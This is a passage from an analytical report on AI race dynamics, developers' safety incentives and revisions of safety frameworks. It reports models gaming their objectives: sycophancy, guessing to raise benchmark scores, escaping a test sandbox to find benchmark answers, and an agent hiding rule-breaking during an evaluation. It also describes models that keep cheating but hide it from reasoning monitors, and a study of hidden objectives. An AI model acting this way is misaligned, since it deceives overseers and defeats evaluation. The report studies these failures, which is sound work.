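where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* is how strongly a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, this is 3 × 0.25% for waiting and shared danger, plus 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 for the contest, or about 8.3% in total. A racing developer therefore rejects a delay that removes 5% of danger, although all three would gain if they accepted it together.

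| Who sets the speed | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three separate developers, with no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. The period still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would make it about 2,900 times larger by then. No government has proposed anything this strict. The last row, a 12-month delay, is closer to the current debate, since that is about the longest delay Amodei thinks democracies can risk. It would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

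The contest seems to explain most of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after each developer already counts all the danger it creates closes only the last 39%. The contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so the average of 65% is a fairer summary than either figure.

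### What restraint and extra safety work achieve

If only one developer adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Milder restraint by one developer achieves about the same proportion of the reduction that an equally mild common rule would. If one developer cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if a rule held all three to 10%.

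Gan also tests a rule that requires more safety work but doesn't restrict speed. Raising every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the risk only to 53.6%, because all three move the rest of their computing power into capability research. With a common rule on speed, the same safety share reduces the risk to 4.1%. Racing developers also speed up when safety methods improve. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% after developers sped up.

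Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord can lower risk by making developers do more safety work, but it doesn't slow them, because each gains as much from speed as before. The calculation leaves out how well the audits work. An auditor who could delay a release would in effect limit speed.

The race would also slow to the common rule's pace if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer would bear in full the danger its research added to. Developers share far less than this in practice, because open-weight models trail the frontier and a finished model reveals less than the research behind it. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out.

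### How much depends on the inputs

The 75% chance of catastrophe is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the upper end of a range. The 18 months come from the same scenario. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The model's new findings are therefore its comparisons with the common rule.

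Gan repeats the calculation with an assumed risk of 25%. A common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. A racing developer will delay for a month only if that removes at least 1.7% of the danger. This threshold is about seven times the one under the common rule, compared with 33 times in the main case. The contest explains 44% of the gap on average, so the shared danger becomes the larger cause.

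If the risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed behaviour, however strong the contest is. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed race. At 10%, the shared danger and what developers lose by waiting are enough to make them go faster than the assumed speed, even if they gain nothing by arriving early. A month's delay at that speed would remove 0.63% of danger, so a common rule would still slow them. People who think the risk is fairly small can therefore still have reason to want a common rule, but they would gain much less from it.

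Some of the model's simplifications matter more than its numbers. Its developers earn nothing from customers along the way, so they can divert all their computing power to research. Anthropic depends on revenue from customers and could hardly do the same. Each developer in the model also sets its research share once, without adjusting it in response to a rival, and the danger ends when the period does. The common rule maximises the developers' own payoff. The best rule for the public could be stricter, because the calculation ignores everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, or looser, because it also ignores what the public loses by waiting for better AI.

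### More developers, or fewer?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each developer has a share of a fixed pool of resources and splits that share between speed and safety. When there are more developers, each puts a larger part of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

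Developers race at an expected loss only when the number of competitors is above a critical threshold, and extra resources make the race safer only below that threshold. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer but a race between two or three developers more dangerous.

A year earlier, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) modeled players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. In this model, the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn's two race models therefore predict opposite effects from adding competitors, which is a good reason not to base merger policy on either.

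Gan's results are closer to the 2026 paper's, although each developer in Gan's model brings its own computing power instead of sharing a fixed pool. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If every extra developer also adds a fixed amount of danger, each may choose to do less research as more developers join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

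Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may release AI too early when being first is an advantage, and that this is more likely when their systems are technologically similar. But companies may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. If each hopes another will go first, too few enter the market.

### Does restraint spread?

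The 2026 AGI paper reaches a more optimistic conclusion than Gan about a developer that slows down alone. According to the University of Chicago, the paper finds that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. It also suggests that a public AI project that puts safety before speed could make private developers more careful. Switzerland is working on a similar project.

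Gan shows that when one of two equal developers slows down slightly, the other does too. With more developers, rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what each developer keeps whoever wins. The prize must be more than three times that amount with three developers, and more than eight times with four. If it is smaller, rivals speed up. Amodei's hope that careful practices will spread therefore has more support in a race between two companies than in one among four or five, at least where the practice slows a developer down.

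Neither paper includes the recruitment and reputation effects that Amodei relies on. These effects might help a careful developer even when the calculation above is unfavorable to it.

### When developers can watch and respond

In the race models so far, developers commit themselves at the start. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two developers see what the other is doing and change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge grows at a steady speed *g*, slower than the developers' top speed of 1. AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety researchers understand. Once the leading developer goes beyond that, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

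A developer that slows down to keep pace with safety gives up a fraction 1 − *g* of its possible speed. Its profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. If it slows down alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)*α*. If both slow down, each also loses less to the other's progress, so its profit growth falls by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Behaviour changes at these two values.

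| Danger created by racing | What self-interested developers do |
|---|---|
| Less than the cost of slowing together | Race, since pacing can't last |
| Between the two costs | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| More than the cost of slowing alone | Pacing can last, and racing regardless of the rival no longer pays |

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two costs are 0.5 and 1. The danger, 0.9, lies between them. If the developers start level, each gets 0.40 from slowing down together and 0.345 from racing. But a developer with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races, so it will race too. Each wants to slow down if the other does, so a government may only have to convince each developer that the other will. That is easier than permanently outweighing a temptation to cheat.

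The result also means that developers cooperate only if they believe the danger is serious. Otherwise they race, and no threat of future retaliation can deter them.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a developer can build a stronger model internally and its rival finds out only when the model is released. If the danger in the example stays constant at 0.9, then under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing in secret is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and up to 0.417 if the secret lasts a very long time. Pacing is still worth 0.40, so a developer gains by cheating only if detection takes long enough. This supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, who would see internal models before competitors do.

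Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found in their 2016 model that information about rivals made the race more dangerous, while in the 2026 model it makes restraint easier. Developers in the 2016 model choose only once, so a team that sees a close rival can respond only by taking less care. In the 2026 model, they keep choosing, so a developer that sees its rival cheat can start racing again, and the rival knows this in advance. Information about rivals' progress could therefore do harm, while information about whether they are keeping to an agreement does good. An evaluator could report whether developers are keeping to the agreement without revealing their progress.

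Better safety research also has opposite effects in the two 2026 models. In Gan's model, developers speed up when safety research becomes more productive, because the danger is lower and further delay reduces it by less. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers find it easier to hold back when safety knowledge grows faster, because the safe speed is closer to their top speed and they give up less by keeping to it.

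The threat of a shared catastrophe doesn't always encourage restraint, however. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China as rivals that would both be ruined if either caused a disaster. Because the ruin is the same whoever causes it, it cancels out when each side compares moving first with letting the other move first, so both may release AI early even when they expect to lose by doing so. Smaller disasters don't deter them either, because the winner still takes everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of disaster still affects a developer's choice, because holding back can make the whole race safe if its rival also holds back.

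### When a rule would go too far

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Moniz Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts asked when a government should not regulate the AI race. In their model, companies choose between safe and unsafe development and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe companies move faster but risk losing their gains to a setback.

If setbacks are very likely, companies choose safety without being forced to. If setbacks are rare, both companies and society gain from faster development, so punishing it does harm. A rule helps only between these extremes, where companies prefer to take risks that society would rather they avoided. When the race takes a long time to win, society would, under some conditions, benefit from more risk-taking than companies choose.

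In a later paper (2022), the same four researchers suggested a way for governments to avoid over-regulation without knowing the exact level of risk. Companies could choose whether to sign a binding safety pledge, and only those that signed and broke it would face a penalty. In the short races the researchers studied, this approach did better than punishing all risky development.

How far this applies to frontier AI depends on who gets hurt. If unsafe development can also kill people outside the industry, society will want companies to take care even at levels of risk the companies find acceptable, so a rule helps in more cases. The companies that could do the most damage might also be the least willing to sign a pledge.

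### People in a simplified race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a game based on this work, paired as rival technology companies. In each round, both chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced them 1 step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5. An unsafe move also earned more money immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

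The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's own risk was this maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were unsafe. For example, someone in the 90% group who played unsafely a third of the time faced a 30% risk.

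A small lead was extremely valuable in this game, which gave players a reason to make an occasional unsafe move. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe moves would get 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe move, that player would win the whole prize and expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group. Playing unsafely in every round against a safe rival would bring only about 12 points.

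The main analysis covered 338 people and 2,888 decisions. Participants played unsafely in 64% of decisions when the maximum risk was 10%, and in about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. People's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, didn't predict how they played either.

The clearest other pattern was that players responded to their rivals. After a rival's unsafe move, a player who had just played safely had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafely next. This resembles tit for tat, in which players copy the other's last move, and it fits the argument that developers will hold back more readily if they can see their rivals doing so.

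The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had made a safe move, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. But this effect was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded players' first moves. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the pattern was absent or slightly reversed. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

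Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition changed behaviour. Only the winner bore the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the loser and people outside the race. People might be more careful when other people's lives are at risk than when they could lose £2 of their own, or they might be less careful because others share the loss.

### Language models in the same race

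In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, people had played unsafely 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people differed widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of strategies.

The researchers also ran races with three to five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors. For GPT-5-nano, the rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5-nano also played unsafely more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When its instructions described it as willing to take risks, it instead played unsafely more often when leading than when last.

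Those instructions affected unsafe play far more than the state of the race did. Switching from the most cautious instructions to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the AI model. A developer's choice of instructions could outweigh most of the competitive pressure in this game.

It is unclear how well the seven main models could follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The seven main models might have done better, but they didn't take that test. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how AI agents would behave if a developer let them make real decisions about speed and safety.

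### Data that would test the race models

The most important unknown is how much a month's delay reduces the danger. Nobody can measure this for catastrophes that haven't happened, but developers could count lesser failures, such as agents entering systems without permission, and compare AI models that had extra months of safety work with those that didn't. If the extra time made little difference, the case for slowing down would be much weaker in all of these calculations.

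Developers also know how they divide their computing power, and reporting this regularly would test Gan's prediction that compulsory safety work leads to more capability research. Records from OpenAI, Google and xAI could show whether they slowed down, carried on or sped up when Anthropic postponed its pretraining during the delays of late 2026. The dates on which developers finished their internal models would show how long a rival could race in secret.

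Further experiments could give some players no competitor, make everyone bear the losses from a disaster, or add an inspector who catches a known share of unsafe moves. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns. They found that players respond to their rivals, so each unsafe move an inspector prevents should also give the other player less reason to make one. The inspector's effect should therefore be larger than the fines alone would suggest.

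## Whether training objectives and checks inside models survive commercial pressure

Developers can train a model only towards something they can measure. The easiest things to measure are often the ones they compete on, such as whether users like an answer, how the model ranks on public tests and how many tasks it completes. A model can do well on all three without being honest or safe. Hendrycks predicted on theoretical grounds that AI systems would game their objectives, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows how this happens and what it takes to prevent it.

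### When users' approval becomes the target

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

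OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

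In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64. Training can therefore produce a model that flatters users even if nobody at the company wants that.

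OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before launch. Its automated tests looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the company used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress. Managers weighed the good user data against a few testers' impressions and chose to launch.

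OpenAI doesn't blame competition, and a company without rivals could have made the same mistake. But the evidence for launching was the kind of data that predicts commercial success, while the evidence against it wasn't quantified. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user data look good.

The company noticed this failure within a weekend because the flattery was obvious. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If a model slowly made people dependent on it, its results in short trials could look good for much longer.

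### When benchmark scores become the target

Developers advertise their models' scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring teaches models to guess when they are unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

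Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It knows the answers to 600 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| Scoring rule | Score if it always guesses | Score if it admits what it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 700 | 600 |
| Each wrong answer costs 1 point | 400 | 600 |

If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 75% for a 3-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test's instructions, to make clear how confident a model should be before answering.

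The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a false answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it fails to answer a factual question correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These models all compete near the frontier, so competition evidently doesn't force every developer to sell a model that often guesses when it doesn't know.

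Scoring can also reward honesty. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63%. But Argon guessed wrongly on 15% of the questions it missed, compared with 51% for Astra. The firm's combined score, which counts wrong answers against a model, reduced Astra's lead from 13 points to one, with Astra at 43 and Argon at 42. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains on the firm's overall index partly to its lower rate of false answers, and those gains returned Google to the top three developers.

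An index that many buyers consult works like a weak common rule because a change in its scoring affects every developer at once. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total and avoiding false answers counts for 5%. If those weights apply directly, the model in the table would gain 1 index point for accuracy by always guessing, but lose 5 for giving false answers.

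A smaller increase in guessing lowers the index score much less. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of false answers is 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, which alone would lower its score by only about half a point. Its total score still rose by 5 points. The index therefore discourages constant bluffing, but a developer can easily offset a small increase in bluffing by improving the model elsewhere.

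### When models game the grading

A model can also raise its score by cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Bengio and colleagues had warned in February that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often.

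Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton's argument that training models on people's ratings rewards a model for getting a high score, not for wanting to help. Christiano, who helped invent the method, considers this a central danger. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he described a Claude agent that had broken rules to complete a task during a government safety evaluation and then tried to hide what it had done.

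Christiano opened the lectures by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. In an interview a few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

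These figures are one expert's judgement. The cheating that developers have seen so far shows that models sometimes pursue a score in ways their developers didn't intend, but it doesn't establish how likely a takeover is. Christiano also thinks competition makes the problem harder to fix. He fears that companies will continue despite known problems because they expect someone else to do so anyway, which could create a "race to the bottom among AI developers" (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

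Developers have a commercial reason to stop the cheating that customers notice, since customers don't want to pay for a programming agent that only pretends to have fixed a program. Google reported that the cheating rate of Gemini 4 Carbon had fallen to 0%, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026). Benchmark makers are responding too. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests whose questions or answers are private "to prevent gaming", and such tests now make up 60% of its index.

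A grader that catches most cheating still rewards the cheating it misses. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping much more capable systems under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### What safety measures have cost

Moonshot published an unusually direct measurement when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It had found that the model became better at breaking into software as training continued, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

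Moonshot then tested two versions of the model in-house on attacks against real software flaws. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The removal thus doubled the number of failed tasks, but the released model still did far better than Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. The removal reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 by about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7.

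Moonshot seems to have given up little for safety. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The comparison of the two versions covered only hacking, though, so it doesn't show whether the removal also made the model slightly worse at ordinary programming. Moonshot did give up a lead over DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, whose open-weight model scored 85.7% on the hacking test, according to Moonshot.

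Moonshot may have acted partly to look responsible, for reasons that had little to do with its customers. British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July, the White House had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. We can't tell how much either influenced the company.

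Removing dangerous material from training data is especially useful for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have used fewer than 100 training examples to reverse attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" something, while models that never saw the dangerous material resist misuse better. It also warns that limiting abilities can conflict with commercial aims, because the programming skills customers want also help attackers.

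Researchers have measured the overhead of several other safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the classifiers that screen requests to Anthropic's models. Anthropic published a version of these classifiers that uses less compute in January 2026.

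| Safeguard | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing biological weapons material (O'Brien and colleagues) | The models resisted long attempts to teach them the material again | No noticeable loss of other abilities |
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 (Sharma and colleagues) | The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4% | 23.7% more computing power to run the model, and 0.38 percentage points more refusals of ordinary requests |
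| Anthropic's classifiers, 2026 | Strong protection against similar attacks | About 1% more computing power, and refusals of about 0.05% of ordinary requests |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its models | Warnings when models misbehave during their work | About 20% as much computing power as the work itself |

The extra computation needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to 1% in a year. A developer in a price war would be tempted to switch off classifiers with the higher overhead but would hardly notice the lower one. Research that reduces a safeguard's overhead can therefore do as much to keep it in use as a promise or a fine. But developers tend to publish results that make their safeguards look good, so the typical overhead may be higher than these figures suggest.

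### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, usually in ordinary language, and a second model can check this text for signs of misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested such a monitor at OpenAI on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of one kind of cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

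The researchers then also rewarded the model for reasoning that the monitor did not flag. The model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to train a model's reasoning to look good, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result.

Written reasoning can also be incomplete even when nobody has trained it to look good. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the right answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. A model may therefore be unsafe even if a monitor finds nothing suspicious in its reasoning.

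Competition gives developers two reasons to give up readable reasoning. Customers may see the text, so a developer may want it to sound polite and confident, and generating text is slow and expensive. Gemini 4 Carbon produces about 123,000 tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' index. At Google's standard price of $20 per million, these make up about $2.46 of the $7.76 cost per task. If a new design did most of its reasoning in internal numbers and produced only a quarter as many tokens, the cost per task would fall by about $1.85, or 24%. Artificial Analysis publishes both the cost and the number of tokens per task, so buyers would see the saving at once, but they wouldn't see that monitoring had become harder.

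*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at several competing developers, warns that such designs could end this kind of monitoring. The paper asks developers to consider how readable a model's reasoning is when they decide how to train it. A developer that follows this advice when its competitors don't may have to sell a slower or more expensive model.

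### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it runs, without relying on explanations the model generates. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so this inspection could reveal problems that ordinary tests miss.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Because the successful teams used both the training data and the model's internals, the experiment shows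 the value of deep access more clearly than the value of any one tool.

Inspecting a model's internals can also take little compute. Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers need partly by screening every conversation with a simple check of the model's internal activity, and running the more demanding classifier only on conversations that looked suspicious. This works when researchers know what they are looking for. Searching for an unknown fault takes skilled people much longer, and may have to be repeated for each new model.

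### Which safeguards need outside support

A developer is likely to keep a safeguard without outside pressure if it costs little or customers value it. Cheap classifiers should survive for the first reason, and protection against prompt injection and against agents that fake their results for the second. It is less clear whether developers will keep making models admit what they don't know. Customers benefit from this honesty but also like a model that always has an answer, so developers' incentives depend partly on how the main benchmarks score wrong guesses.

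Developers are likely to keep removing dangerous knowledge from their models where few customers want it, as with biological weapons. They are less likely to keep removing hacking skills, which security teams will pay for and which are hard to separate from good programming. Moonshot's partial removal may be about as much as a developer will do voluntarily while its rivals' models keep the full ability.

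Expensive monitoring, such as OpenAI's, and long searches for hidden faults are much more exposed to commercial pressure, because customers can't see how well a developer does either. A rule could require a minimum amount of monitoring, but in Gan's race model compulsory safety work achieves much less without a limit on speed.

Readable reasoning is probably the safeguard that most needs a rule common to all developers. A developer that gives it up could immediately gain a faster and cheaper model, and its rivals would then have to follow or lose customers. Under such a rule, outside evaluators could train a copy of each new model to misbehave in known ways and measure how much of the misbehaviour a monitor catches by reading the reasoning. Developers could change their designs as long as the monitor still worked.

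## Whether developers keep their commitments when these become costly

Developers write their own safety promises, so they can weaken a promise by revising it instead of breaking it. By the summer of 2026, seven of the twelve companies with a published safety framework had revised theirs at least once, and researchers can compare the versions line by line. Checking whether a company kept its promises is harder, because outsiders can't see most of the work.

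### What changed in twelve revisions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. A change counted as material only if it altered what the company had to do, for example by replacing "will" with "may" or by removing one of the dangers to test for.

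Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed a commitment or moved it out of the framework. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020 to 2024 rates. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold. In its announcement, the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

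| Revision | Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | Material changes the developer's explanation didn't fully identify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 82% | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 93% | 67% |
| OpenAI, first version to second (2025) | 94% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 74% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 38% | 48% |
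| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 46% | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 69% | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 73% | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions together | 65% | No explanation published |

The 75% figure excludes new commitments. Developers added 173, a third of them in Meta's latest revision, and if each counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened a framework falls to about 48%. The frameworks could still have become less strict overall, because a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to pause, and the study didn't weight commitments by importance.

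Developers published an explanation, such as a list of changes or a blog post, with eight of the revisions. These explanations omitted all or part of what happened in 64% of the material changes. That figure includes changes mentioned only in general terms, for example when a developer announced that it had changed its procedures without saying how. The explanations left out 30% of the material changes altogether.

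When developers explained changes to their commitments, they described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings but were hardly more likely to leave them out. On the strict count, they failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, because the people who write these explanations may simply be keen on the new measures.

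In the study, a Claude model did the first round of coding, other Claude models checked it, and no person except the author coded the changes independently. The checkers agreed closely about which commitments had become weaker, but less closely about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. Anthropic, one of the companies studied, makes Claude. There is no sign that this made the coding lenient towards Anthropic, since leaving the company out lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%.

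All these figures describe the wording of commitments. A company can weaken a promise and still do the work it covered, or leave the promise unchanged and neglect that work.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic removed its original promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic said that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing them didn't prove that the danger was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

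Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards alone. One of RAND's security standards is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, and RAND describes meeting that standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to step in by the time such measures became necessary, but it wrote that governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

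Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which is a collective action problem. But it acknowledged in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen. So far, it had been able to add the safeguards its old policy required at "reasonable costs". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. We can't tell from this how it would have chosen, but a developer may drop this kind of promise before it is needed.

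An earlier revision followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. That same month, it removed the requirement that security for those models protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do this, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing the safeguards than by stealing a model. It may have been right, but the change also made the security standard easier to meet just as the standard took effect.

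Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise it. The company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky also wrote, as Gallagher reports, that the strict promises in the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in to it. But a company has much more reason to dispute an ambiguous test result if a bad result would force it to halt work than if it would only have to publish a report.

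### What replaced the promise

The February 2026 policy replaces the general promise to pause with three narrower promises about highly capable models, each of which depends on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
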